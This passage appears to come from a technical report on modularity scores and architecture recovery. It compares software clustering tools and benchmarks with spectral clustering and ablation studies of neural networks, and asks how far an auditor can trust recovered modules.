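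Lutellier and colleagues encountered this problem with the Chromium browser. The recovery tool ACDC divided the browser into more than 2,000 clusters, and this division's TurboMQ was 400 times higher than the other tools' scores. The researchers fixed this by dividing TurboMQ by the number of clusters, which gives the average cluster factor. On this measure, the three pairs drop to last place.

Averaging, however, creates the opposite bias. The division in the last row of the table puts everything in one module, which is useless to an auditor but has a perfect average cluster factor, n-cut and C. Researchers who use these scores therefore have to fix the number of modules in advance or limit it some other way. Filan and colleagues set it to 12 in their main experiments.

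Even when the number of groups is fixed, a good score can be misleading. Filan and colleagues sometimes got an n-cut close to zero because small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest of the network. A division into eleven such groups and a twelfth containing everything else would score almost perfectly, even if the twelfth had no modular structure. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. Retraining was reasonable for a study of typical networks, but an auditor has to assess the network as it is.

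*Java Source-code Clustering* (2012) tries to discourage very small clusters and uneven cluster sizes. Its score is twice the sum of the cluster factors, plus the number of clusters, minus the number of clusters with only one or two classes (units of Java code), minus the difference in size between the largest and smallest clusters. The penalty for uneven sizes is hard to justify, because a program with one module of 50 classes and one of 5 loses 45 points, while each module can earn at most 3.

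Q avoids the problem with a single module, since putting everything in one module always scores 0. But maximizing Q tends to merge small modules in large graphs. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of a ring of 30 groups, each with five nodes. Every node is linked to every other node in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The 30 groups are obviously the modules, but dividing the graph that way gives a Q of 0.876, while merging the groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888.

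This happens because the expected number of links between two small groups falls as the graph grows. In this ring it is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Neighbouring groups are joined by one link, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. The average cluster factor also wrongly favours the pairs, rising from 0.91 to 0.95. Plain TurboMQ correctly scores the 30 groups higher, at 27.3 against 14.3 for the pairs, so its bias towards many modules is sometimes useful.

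Fortunato and Barthélemy show that maximizing Q can merge two modules joined by a single link if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. In a network with a billion equally weighted connections, that threshold is about 22,000 links. A mechanism that responds to a rare trigger could easily be smaller than this, and an auditor would want to see it separately. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking for further divisions inside every module the search finds.

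### Comparing a score with chance

A positive Q doesn't prove that the modules are real, because Q subtracts what chance would produce for a partition chosen in advance, whereas researchers normally search for the best one. Even a random graph has places where links happen to bunch together, and a search will find them, as *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* demonstrated with calculations and simulations. *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021) cites a proof that random graphs with three links per node almost always allow a Q above 2/3. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention 0.3 to 0.4 as the usual sign of real modules, but warn that a value of Q means nothing until someone compares it with random graphs of the same size. *When are networks truly modular?* reaches the same conclusion.

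For a neural network, the usual baseline is a copy with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, divided the shuffled network with the same algorithm, and calculated its n-cut. They repeated this 50 times for most networks and counted how often a shuffled copy scored at least as well as the original. Shuffling preserves each layer's weight values, so a lower n-cut in the original must come from how training arranged them. The division algorithm has to be rerun on each shuffled copy, just as Saha and colleagues trained new maps on their shuffled answers.

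The result depends on what the shuffle preserves. The six-neuron network has 15 pairs of neurons, seven of which are connected, four with a weight of 4 and three with a weight of 2. If the shuffle can place the weights on any of the pairs, there are 225,225 arrangements, and only about 0.6% of them can be divided in two with an n-cut of 0.18 or less. If it can only swap weights among the seven existing connections, 9 of the 35 arrangements (26%) do as well as the original. So the low n-cut comes mostly from which neurons are connected, and the sizes of the weights add little.

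Filan and colleagues pruned (removed) most of the weights from networks, then ran both kinds of shuffle on the pruned networks. The second kind moved only the remaining weights. They also compared trained networks with untrained ones. This comparison shows whether training changed the score, but not whether training did more than change the sizes of the weights.

A division can beat its baseline and still separate the modules poorly. For the image classifier ResNet-50, Filan and colleagues report an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for the shuffled copies, whose standard deviation was 0.001. The difference is statistically very large but small in size. Dividing each n-cut by the 12 groups shows that about 34% of an average group's link weight leads out of it in the original, compared with 35% in the shuffled copies. An auditor should look at the 34% first, because it measures how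 much coupling remains.

The comparison also doesn't show that the modules do meaningful jobs. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to memorise random labels for images of random noise, a task with no meaningful subtasks for modules to perform. All ten that they trained without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) still had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies.

### The same network with a different score

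All these scores assume that a large weight means a close connection. Newman warns that this isn't true of every graph. For example, many people fly between Los Angeles and Tokyo, but the two cities are neither close together nor alike. Neural networks have a worse problem, because someone can change the weights without changing what the network does.

The rescaling described earlier does this for any ReLU neuron, the kind that turns negative values into zero. If A3 is one, rescaling it changes the scores for the obvious partition a great deal:

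| Version of the network | n-cut | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| A3's inputs × 10, output ÷ 10 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| A3's inputs ÷ 10, output × 10 | 1.18 | −0.09 | 0.12 |

The first change makes the modules look almost completely separate according to the n-cut and C, but less modular according to Q, because nearly all the weight is now in one of them. The second change makes the same modules look worse than chance. These effects come from rescaling some neurons and not others. Multiplying every weight in a graph by the same number doesn't cause them, as *On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach* (2011) notes for Q. A developer who had to show an auditor a low n-cut could produce one in a few minutes by rescaling selected neurons.

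Filan and colleagues noticed the problem when they trained networks to be easier to divide. Training could have improved the score just by rescaling neurons, so after each step they scaled every hidden neuron until the squares of its constant and incoming weights added up to 2, and changed its outgoing weights to compensate. If all six neurons in the example follow this rule and have constants of zero, all three versions in the table end up with the same weights and an n-cut of 0.38. The rule removes the ambiguity, but 0.38 is no more correct than the original 0.18, because a different rule would give a different number.

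A connection with a small weight can also determine what a system does. Suppose the weight from A3 to B1 is only 0.02, which makes the n-cut 0.002. Suppose also that A3 is 1 when a customer has authorised a payment and 0 otherwise, and that the system makes the payment whenever B3 is above zero. The B neurons are ReLU neurons with constants of zero and no other inputs. When A3 is 1, B1 is 0.02, B2 is 0.08 and B3 is 4 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.36, so the system makes the payment. When A3 is 0, all three B neurons are 0, so it does not. A low n-cut therefore does not limit how much one module can affect another.

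### Measuring influence instead of weight

One remedy is to measure how much a connection matters when the network runs. A simple version replaces the weight w from neuron i to neuron j with

s = |w| × σᵢ / σⱼ

where σ is the standard deviation of a neuron's activation over a set of inputs. If A3's activation becomes ten times as large, so does its σ, which exactly cancels the changes to its incoming and outgoing weights. The n-cut, Q and C of a graph built from these strengths are therefore the same for all three versions of the network.

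Ablation has the same advantage, because setting A3 to zero has the same effect on B1 in all three versions. A gradient on its own lacks this advantage, because it measures the effect of changing A3 by one unit, and rescaling changes what one unit means. Multiplying the gradient by A3's activation solves this.

These measures still treat each neuron separately. In a transformer's residual stream, someone can rotate the axes and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, which mixes the individual numbers together but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a set of axes that avoids this problem, called the interaction basis. They record how a layer's activations vary together over many inputs and how strongly the network's output responds to each direction. They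 then choose axes that separate both kinds of variation at once, dropping directions that are never active or that have no effect on the output. Stretching, rotating or otherwise mixing the layer's original axes in any reversible linear way leads to the same basis, except that some axes may point the opposite way. (Ties between directions can leave some of the choice open.)

Bushnaq and colleagues also derive another way to add up coupling. They ignore links between modules that are weaker than a cutoff, divide the strength of each remaining link by the cutoff, and add the logarithms. With a cutoff of 0.01, one link of strength 1 contributes log₁₀(100) = 2, and two links of strength 0.1 together contribute log₁₀(10) + log₁₀(10) = 2. The sum of squares used in C would treat the single strong link as 50 times as important as the two weak ones together. The logarithmic rule therefore gives more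 weight to the number of separate channels in an interface, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know.

The heuristic argument for this rule assumes that the links act independently, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the result a rough starting guess. They also report that a follow-up study found a variant of the interaction basis useful on toy models but much less useful on language models. For now, the simpler measures are probably better for large models.

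Influence measures, unlike weights, depend on which inputs the researcher tries. Suppose A3 is 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.001. If B1's other inputs make it vary by about 1, the link from A3 has a strength of 2 × 0.001/1 = 0.002, although A3 may completely change the output on the rare input where it is active. If that input is missing from the sample, the measured strength is zero. An auditor can partly guard against this by recording each link's largest effect as well as its average, and by including inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour. The largest effect in a sample is still a lower bound on the link's largest possible effect.

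## How accurately tools recover the architecture of legacy software

A good coupling score does not show that a tool has found the right modules, because a graph can divide neatly in the wrong places. Checking the result requires knowing the correct modules. Software engineers can sometimes learn these by asking the people who wrote the program, and they have used the answers to grade recovery tools. Since nobody can ask the designer of an ordinary neural network where its modules are, these grades are probably the best evidence of how far to trust modules recovered from a dependency graph.

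### Obtaining a ground truth

A ground-truth architecture is a division of a system's code into modules, certified by the system's developers. Developers who know a system well rarely have much time, so researchers usually draft the architecture and ask a developer to correct it. Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2012), in *A Framework for Obtaining the Ground Truth in Architectural Recovery*, tried this on Hadoop. They assigned code to modules using written principles, some generic, some specific to the kind of program and some specific to Hadoop. A year later, *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures* (Garcia, Krka and colleagues, 2013) described recovering the architectures of four open-source systems with limited but critical help from the systems' engineers.

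This work is slow, taking an average of 107 hours for each of seven systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines of code, according to Lutellier and colleagues. For the Chromium browser, which has about ten million lines, they first showed a developer the output of a recovery tool called ACDC. The developer replied that most of the clusters made no sense, and suggested starting from how the code is organised in the project's build files, which tell the compiler which source files to combine. The researchers then wrote a simple program that drafted an architecture from the folders and build files, and spent hundreds of hours correcting it. For example, the draft separated two modules called webkit_gpu and content_gpu because they were in different folders, although both help to display graphics. It took two years of meetings and emails to reach a version that one of Chromium's main developers would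 certify.

Even a certified architecture isn't the only correct one. Experts may disagree about the same system, and architects don't agree on whether modules should contain smaller modules. Chromium's developers think of the browser's architecture as nested, so the researchers had to flatten it into 67 modules before comparing it with the tools' output. Certified architectures can also contain mistakes. The one for ArchStudio, a program for designing software architectures, had inconsistencies and missing files that its main architect later corrected.

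Lutellier and colleagues suggest that future work have two groups of engineers independently certify the architecture of the same system and measure how closely the groups agree. Without that check, nobody knows what score a second expert would get, so it is hard to say whether a tool that scores 80 out of 100 has done badly or about as well as a person could.

The draft can also bias the result. Link and colleagues point out that if researchers prepare it with a recovery tool, the final architecture will reflect that tool's approach, which may give similar tools an advantage. The Chromium draft came from folders and build files, so methods that use either may score too well on Chromium.

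### Three scores for closeness to the truth

MoJoFM counts the operations needed to turn the recovered division into the ground truth. Only two operations are allowed, moving one file to another module and joining two whole modules:

MoJoFM = 100 × (1 − operations needed / most operations any division could need)

A second score, a2a (short for "architecture-to-architecture"), also counts adding and removing files and modules. It divides the total by the work of building both divisions from nothing:

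a2a = 100 × (1 − operations needed / operations to build both divisions)

Cluster coverage is the share of ground-truth modules that some recovered module overlaps by more than a threshold, such as 50%. The overlap between two modules is the number of files they share divided by the number of files in the larger one.

Suppose a program has twelve files, and its developers divide them into three modules of four. The worst possible division needs nine operations. Here is how four recovered divisions would score:

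| Recovered division | MoJoFM | a2a | Modules covered at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file in the wrong module | 89 | 98 | 3 of 3 |
| Each module split into two pairs | 67 | 84 | 0 of 3 |
| Three modules of four, with the files mixed as evenly as possible | 33 | 89 | 0 of 3 |
| All twelve files in one module | 11 | 81 | 0 of 3 |

The a2a column is of little use. A division that separates nothing scores 81, and the thoroughly mixed division scores higher than the one that only splits the true modules in half. The denominator of a2a includes the operations needed to build both divisions, and each division takes two operations per file (adding it, then moving it into a module). The denominator is therefore more than four times the number of files, while correcting a misplaced file takes only one operation. If both divisions have the same files and the same number of modules, a2a can't fall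 below 75, even if every file is in the wrong place.

MoJoFM has a milder bias, toward tools that produce many small modules, because joining two modules counts as one operation regardless of their size. It is also meant for comparing divisions that contain the same files. Lutellier and colleagues note that when the files differ, a tool could score 100 by outputting a single module that contains one made-up file.

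Coverage is the most useful of the three for an auditor, who wants to know whether particular modules are right. But it is lenient, because with a threshold of 66%, a recovered module of 100 files can count as a match even when 33 of its files belong elsewhere and it lacks 33 files it should contain.

### How ACDC, Bunch and ARC group files

ACDC, the Algorithm for Comprehension-Driven Clustering, looks for patterns that people use when they describe a program. Its main pattern is the dominator. A file dominates another if every path to the second file in the dependency graph passes through the first. Suppose main.c calls print.c and sort.c, print.c calls font.c and page.c, and nothing else calls those two. Every path to font.c and page.c goes through print.c, so ACDC can group the three files. If sort.c also called font.c, print.c would no longer dominate it. (In this example main.c dominates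 everything, but ACDC tries to keep its clusters from getting too big.)

This first stage leaves some files unassigned. The second stage, which York University's description of the algorithm calls orphan adoption, adds each of these files to the module that depends on it most. ACDC also puts utilities, the files that much of the program uses, into a separate cluster called "Support", and it names other clusters after a folder or an important file.

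Bunch starts from a random division of the files and moves one file at a time, keeping the moves that raise the coupling score. One version accepts the first improvement it finds, and a slower version tries every move and takes the best. In the six-neuron network from the previous section, if A3 starts in the B module, moving it to the A module raises TurboMQ from 1.37 to 1.82. No single move can then raise it further, so the search stops. On a larger graph, the search can get stuck at a division that no single move improves, even though a very different one would score higher. In *Bunch*, Mancoridis, Mitchell and colleagues describe changes they made after hearing from users. The change that most improved both quality and speed let designers add what they already knew about the system.

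ARC, short for Architecture Recovery using Concerns, reads the words in the source code:

1. It treats each file as a bag of words, taken from the comments and from the names of functions and variables.
2. A statistical model finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same files.
3. Each file gets a profile, such as 70% topic 12 and 30% topic 40.
4. ARC repeatedly merges the most similar clusters of files until it reaches the number of modules that the user asked for.

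Each topic is meant to correspond to a job the program does, but Link and colleagues found that many don't. One topic for Apache Chukwa consisted largely of words from the software licence that programmers paste at the top of their files. For Hadoop, 67 of the 100 topics included the word "hadoop". The researchers also changed one letter in one comment and ran ARC again, and the MoJoFM between the old and new divisions was only 61.4. The changed letter may not account for all of the difference, because repeated runs on an unchanged version of Chukwa had an average MoJoFM of less than 72 with each other. Either way, an engineer who ran ARC before and after a small repair could not tell what the repair had done to the architecture.

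### Folders against tools

Lutellier and colleagues tested nine variants of six tools on five systems, with up to eight kinds of dependencies. They added k-means, a general-purpose clustering algorithm, and the folder structure, which requires no analysis, as simple baselines.

The table favors the tools by reporting the best score that any of the six reached with any file-level dependencies. The coverage columns use a 50% threshold.

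| System | Best tool, MoJoFM | Folders, MoJoFM | Best tool, coverage | Folders, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 57 | 57 | 27% | 14% |
| Chromium | 73 | 69 | 17% | 4% |
| ITK | 60 | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| ArchStudio | 78 | 88 | 56% | 74% |
| Hadoop | 41 | 63 | 9% | 28% |

The folders score higher than every tool on ArchStudio and Hadoop, and come within four points of the best tool on the other three systems. The tools do better on Bash and Chromium when measured by coverage. ACDC was the only tool that consistently did at least as well as k-means.

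ITK shows how misleading MoJoFM can be. Its folders score 59, yet they don't match any of the 11 ground-truth modules, even when the threshold is lowered to 33%. ITK has thousands of files, and joining small folders into big modules lowers the score very little. This probably also helps ACDC on Chromium, where it scores up to 73 despite dividing the browser into more than 2,000 clusters, compared with 67 in the ground truth. The developer who said that most of ACDC's clusters made no sense may have seen a different run from the ones in the table, but a MoJoFM in the seventies doesn't guarantee a division that a developer would recognise.

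Better dependency data improved recovery, sometimes by a lot. On ArchStudio, ACDC covered 9% of the modules when it used import statements, Java's closest equivalent to file inclusion, and 56% when it used actual symbol use. But the best tool often changed with the type of dependency, so an engineer with a new system can't assume that the tool that did best in an earlier comparison will do best again.

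The largest gains came from treating each module in the build files as a single part. On Chromium, this raised the MoJoFM of another tool, LIMBO, from at most 27 to 79. Some of that gain is circular, because the ground truth for Chromium started from the same build files. The build files also contain the developers' decisions about what belongs together, so the tool had much less to recover.

Some tools were also slow on large systems. On Chromium, ACDC took one to two hours and the faster version of Bunch took 20 to 24 hours. The slower version had not finished after a day, so the researchers scored the division it had reached by then. Chromium's graph has about 300,000 symbol dependencies, far fewer than the number of weights in a large language model.

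### Good coupling scores with the wrong modules

Lutellier and colleagues also calculated the average cluster factor of each division (TurboMQ divided by the number of modules), here on a scale from 0 to 100. This makes it possible to check whether divisions with low coupling are also the ones that developers recognise. On ArchStudio and Hadoop they are not:

| Division | Average cluster factor | MoJoFM |
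|---|---|---|
| ArchStudio, Bunch | 76 | 53 |
| ArchStudio, folders | at most 26 | 88 |
| Hadoop, Bunch | 53 | 28 |
| Hadoop, folders | at most 20 | 63 |

Bunch scores even better on coupling, and worse on accuracy, if the researchers leave out calls whose target depends on the object the program is handling. On ArchStudio, the average cluster factor rises to 85, while one version of Bunch has a MoJoFM of 47. The figures in the table are fairer, because leaving out these calls breaks the graph into disconnected pieces, which inflates the coupling score.

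Real modules can have a lot of coupling. In Parnas's preferred design for the indexing program, the module that reads the text and the module that produces the shifts both call the module that stores the lines. Those calls cross a boundary, so they lower the score of a module that Parnas created on purpose. A search for low coupling might merge the storage module with whichever module calls it most.

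Coupling scores can still help find candidate divisions. *Evaluating the effectiveness of multi-level greedy modularity clustering for software architecture recovery* (2019) tested a method based on modularity, a relative of the score Q, on the same five systems. The method was more accurate than the other tools on most of them, and ran orders of magnitude faster on very large systems. So a search that rewards low coupling can do fairly well on average, even though a good coupling score is weak evidence that any particular division is correct.

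### Refining the results with a language model

Language models have made architecture recovery considerably more accurate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs*, built SemRef, which corrects the output of any recovery tool. When they ran one such tool, ACDC, on ArchStudio, it grouped the files poorly, putting 246 of the 2,305 in one module and creating 80 modules with only one file each.

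SemRef first uses a language model to summarise every file, then to split modules that do several jobs and merge single-file modules that belong together. Next it looks for files that depend more on another module than on their own, and uses the model to decide whether to move them. It then arranges the modules in a hierarchy and revises it until nothing changes. These final revisions contributed the most to accuracy.

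Zhang and colleagues ran ten tools (counting two variants each of Bunch and another tool, WCA) on nine systems. SemRef improved all 90 results, and the averages changed as follows:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MoJoFM | 39 | 67 |
| a2a | 81 | 88 |
| Cluster coverage at 66% | 12% | 28% |

The MoJoFM result is impressive, especially since refining Chromium cost less than three dollars, but more than 70% of the modules still have no good match. The most accurate combination starts from SARIF, a tool that uses dependencies, folders and text. After refinement, its coverage ranges from 19% on ITK to 51% on OODT, a data-management system. On HDC, a camera interface, the combination reaches a MoJoFM of 92 but covers only 33% of the modules.

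These scores also depend on help that a real user wouldn't have. SemRef produces a hierarchy, and Zhang and colleagues graded the level whose number of modules was closest to that of the ground truth. When they always used the top level, the average MoJoFM was 57 and coverage was about 25%. When they always used the bottom level, the figures were 63 and about 24%. Earlier studies gave similar help. Lutellier and colleagues, for instance, told several tools to produce roughly the right number of modules. Link and colleagues object to an earlier comparison that tried many settings and kept the best, because people normally run a recovery tool when they don't know the correct architecture.

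The language model's training data may also have included some of the ground truths, since those for six of the nine systems were public before the data ended. Zhang and colleagues think this had little effect, because the improvement did not differ significantly between systems on four of their five scores. This is some evidence for their view, but three newer systems are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

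Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would probably do better, but the paper's comparison with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that it might not improve coverage much. Starting from SARIF's results, GPT-4o-mini closed 39.5% of the gap to a perfect MoJoFM score and DeepSeek-V3 closed 44.2%. For coverage, they closed 19.3% and 19.7% of the gap.

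Some of the remaining differences from the ground truth may not be errors. In Bash, the ground truth has a module called "general", and SemRef divides most of it into parts such as a command executor and a path manager. Zhang and colleagues argue that this division is also reasonable, and they may well be right. An auditor choosing between the two would need to know what the modules were for.

### Rebuilding programs from recovered designs

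Another way to test a recovered design is to have someone who hasn't seen the program rebuild it from the design. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, did this with AI agents and 29 Python libraries. A language model first wrote three documents about each library, describing its purpose, requirements and architecture. The model worked from a dependency graph and files such as the README, without reading the full source code.

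A coding agent then rebuilt the library from scratch, given either the statement of purpose alone or all three documents. In both conditions it also had 30% of the library's tests and a list of the modules, classes and functions that those tests needed. Sas and colleagues kept the other 70% for grading.

The rebuilt libraries passed 35.8% of the held-out tests when the agent had all three documents and 33.7% when it had the purpose alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The documents did make the structure more like the original, as measured by F1, which combines the share of the agent's modules that exist in the original with the share of the original's modules that the agent created. Excluding the modules that the list revealed, F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.63, and it improved for 17 of the 24 libraries where it could be calculated.

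This is a clever test because it needs no certified architecture. The documents gave the agent a better list of modules, but did not measurably improve how it grouped the code or how the program behaved. To measure grouping, the researchers checked whether the agent kept together the classes and functions that the original kept together. That score went from 0.92 to 0.88, which is not a significant change. The result on behaviour is less certain, because 69% of the runs used up their whole budget of steps, which may have hidden a benefit.

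### Where recovery is nearly perfect

Some recovery tools are much more accurate than these. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues compared nine tools in *Comparison of static analysis architecture recovery tools for microservice applications*. Microservices are small programs that run separately and exchange messages. The best tool had an F1 of 0.86 for detecting characteristics of these applications, and a combination of four tools reached 0.91.

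Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues (2026) came even closer to perfect recovery with robot software in *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems*. ROS 2 is a framework for building robot software from components called nodes. The researchers used a language model to recover the software architecture of a robot that takes apart toy-brick constructions, and compared the result with a reference made by hand. F1 was 1.0 for the individual nodes and 0.98 for how they fit together. The test was small, with about 1,500 lines of code, ten kinds of node and one launch file (a file that starts the nodes). In earlier work, the same approach missed more when the launch files were complicated.

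These tasks are easier in that the programmers have already divided the system into services or nodes, and the code and configuration files name these parts and many of the connections between them. The tool has to find and read those declarations, whereas ACDC and Bunch have to infer which files belong together. A neural network's layers and attention heads are just as easy to list, but nobody has declared what jobs they do or which of them work together.

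### What engineers can do with the results

Recovery tools have been most useful for helping engineers find their way around an unfamiliar program. They give an overview of its structure and a place to start reading, and SemRef also names and summarizes each module. The tools can help with maintenance too. In a case study by Mancoridis and colleagues, Bunch revealed a design flaw in a medium-sized program. Engineers who already have a design in mind can use reflexion models to check the code against it.

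Mistakes do little harm in any of these uses, because an engineer who opens a file that the map has put in the wrong module will notice and move on. Even so, people seem reluctant to depend on recovered modules. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *CIDER*, report that most commercial tools display the code by its package structure, meaning its folders. Link and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on ACDC's output as a basis for further work, because its usefulness depends on circumstances that the user can't predict. They rate ARC's output even lower. Lutellier and colleagues say that their scores can't show whether a recovered architecture is good enough for developers to use, and that finding out would take a study of engineers doing real maintenance.

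Suppose an auditor makes the safety claim that only one module can authorise payments. A single file outside that module that can also authorise them makes the claim false, however accurate the rest of the division is. None of the evaluations above tests this kind of claim. They measure how many files are in the right place on average, and at a coverage of 19% to 51%, the auditor should expect to find important files in the wrong module.

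### How much of the accuracy comes from names and folders

The results from the nine systems that Zhang and colleagues studied roughly show how useful each kind of evidence is. WCA starts with each file in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the clusters with the most similar dependencies. The figures below are averages of the published scores for each system, and coverage again uses the 66% threshold.

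| Method | Main evidence | MoJoFM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCA | Dependencies | 29 | 1% |
| ARC | Words | 30 | 2% |
| ACDC | Dependencies | 47 | 8% |
| SARIF | Dependencies, folders and words | 62 | 18% |
| SARIF with SemRef | The same, plus a language model's reading of the code | 78 | 34% |

The tools also use different algorithms, so the evidence they use can't explain all of the differences in their scores. ACDC and WCA use much the same evidence but score 18 points apart. SARIF also doesn't always score highest. On OODT it scores 24 and ACDC scores 44. But the overall pattern fits the results for folders on the other dataset. The high-scoring methods use what programmers wrote for other people to read, which a trained network doesn't contain.

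The closest comparison for a network is therefore a tool that uses only dependencies, and such a tool found between 1% and 8% of the modules at this threshold. Even this tool had an advantage over one applied to a network, since programmers had already sorted the code into files.

In other respects, the comparison with software makes recovering a network's modules look too hard. The tools that Lutellier and colleagues tested treat a file that uses one function from another file the same as a file that uses twenty, whereas a network's graph can record the strength of each connection. Researchers can also check a network's modules by ablation. But some of the software methods wouldn't work on networks at all. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before, so there are almost no dominators for ACDC to find.

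An auditor could try to replace the missing names with written descriptions of individual neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that such descriptions predict well where a neuron fires, and a tool like SemRef could use them to correct a division based on the graph. But the descriptions would be weaker evidence than file names, because a programmer who names a file print.c knows what it is for, while a description of a neuron is a guess based on the inputs that someone happened to try.

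## Grouping neurons by their connections or activity

Researchers can group the neurons in a trained network by how strongly they connect to each other or by which ones are active together. They tried grouping by connections first.

### Spectral clustering, step by step

Filan and colleagues divide a network by spectral clustering, a general method for splitting a graph into groups. Ideally they would find the partition with the lowest n-cut, the score that is low when little weight crosses between groups. No known method does this quickly for every large graph, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each neuron gets a set of numbers instead of a group label. It has four steps:

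1. **Build the graph.** Each neuron is a node, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons is the weight of their link. In an image network, a node is a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image.
2. **Compute the leading eigenvectors.** An eigenvector here is a list with one number for each neuron. The average of a neuron's neighbours, counting stronger links more, has to equal (1 − λ) times the neuron's own number, with the same λ for every neuron. The leading eigenvectors have the smallest λ, so strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers.
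3. **Group the neurons.** To make k groups, the researcher keeps k eigenvectors, which gives each neuron k coordinates. The k-means algorithm then picks k centres at random, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. **Compare with shuffled weights.** The researcher shuffles the weights within each layer, repeats the first three steps and checks whether the real network has a lower n-cut.

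In the six-neuron network from the section on scoring, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number and has a λ of 0, so it doesn't help. The second has a λ of 0.14:

| A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

A3 has links to A1, A2 and B1 with weights of 2, 4 and 2. The weighted average of its neighbours' numbers is (2 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.96 − 2 × 0.66)/8 = 0.57, which is 0.86 times its own number, as the rule requires. K-means puts the positive numbers in one group and the negative numbers in the other, which is the obvious partition. A3 and B1 have the numbers nearest zero because the link between the two modules joins them.

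### Easier to divide than shuffled copies, but not by much

The group first tried this in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They trained ten small image classifiers on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They pruned 90% of the weights, divided each network into four groups, and did the same with 320 shuffled copies, then repeated the experiment with dropout. The last two columns below show the average n-cut divided by four, which is roughly the share of a group's link weight that leads out of it.

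| Training | Networks that beat all 320 copies | Weight leading out | Same, shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| MNIST, dropout | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were harder to divide than all of their shuffled copies. They also classified only about 42% of test images correctly, so they may not have learned much worth dividing. Even the successes were modest, and the researchers called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". An auditor could hardly check a module separately when 43% of its link weight connects it to neurons outside the module.

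Filan and colleagues looked for the cause in a 2021 paper. Networks that trained on random images and failed to memorise the labels were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies, so the effect seems to come from learning something, and not from the training procedure alone. They then placed two digits side by side in each image. In one version, both halves showed the same digit. In the other, the digits differed and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for the addition task and 0.11 below it for the same-digit task. With clothes instead of digits, the two figures were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35.

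A network trained on a mixture of digits and a line-counting task had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either alone. This contradicted another of the researchers' predictions, that the mixed network would use different neurons for each and so have a lower n-cut than both.

Larger networks also gave mixed results. Each of six classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was easier to divide than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. But in VGG-16, one of the six, about 65% of an average group's link weight leads outside the group, compared with 24% in Inception-V3, probably because Inception-V3 has a modular architecture. Small convolutional networks (image networks built from channels) were mostly no easier to divide than their shuffled copies unless the researchers penalised large weights.

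### Testing the groups by ablation and visualisation

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the groups have particular functions. They grouped neurons by weights in some cases and by correlations between activations in others. They then ablated the neurons of each group that lay in a single layer, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 19 random sets of the same size in the same layer.

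In all five kinds of network tested by ablation, unusually important groups turned up more often than chance would predict. But a few groups can matter a great deal while most hardly matter, and the typical group's importance varied between networks. When groups were made from the weights of a whole network, ablating a typical group in VGG-16 did roughly 50% more damage than ablating a random set. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, it did only about half as much damage as ablating a random set.

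The second test was whether the neurons in a group respond to similar things. Hod and colleagues used optimisation to create an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons, they probably detect related features. The groups usually scored higher than random sets. In the CIFAR-10 network the score was about twice as high for groups made from activations, while in the ImageNet networks it was only around 10% to 20% higher. But the groups weren't specific to particular classes, such as trucks or birds. Ablating a group usually affected the classes more evenly than ablating a random set did.

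These results suggest that some groups detect shared features that many classes need. Surprisingly, groups based on weights stood out about as often as groups based on activations. Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and note that it can't identify what a group does or how the groups relate to each other, both of which an auditor would need to know. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) later called image networks "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which is generous given how much weight crosses between the groups.

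### Training a network to be easier to divide

Golechha and colleagues found even less separation when they divided ordinary networks into modules. They measured separation with C, the share of squared weight inside modules. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, C was 0.6 with two modules, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.60 with two modules but 0.240 with four, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance.

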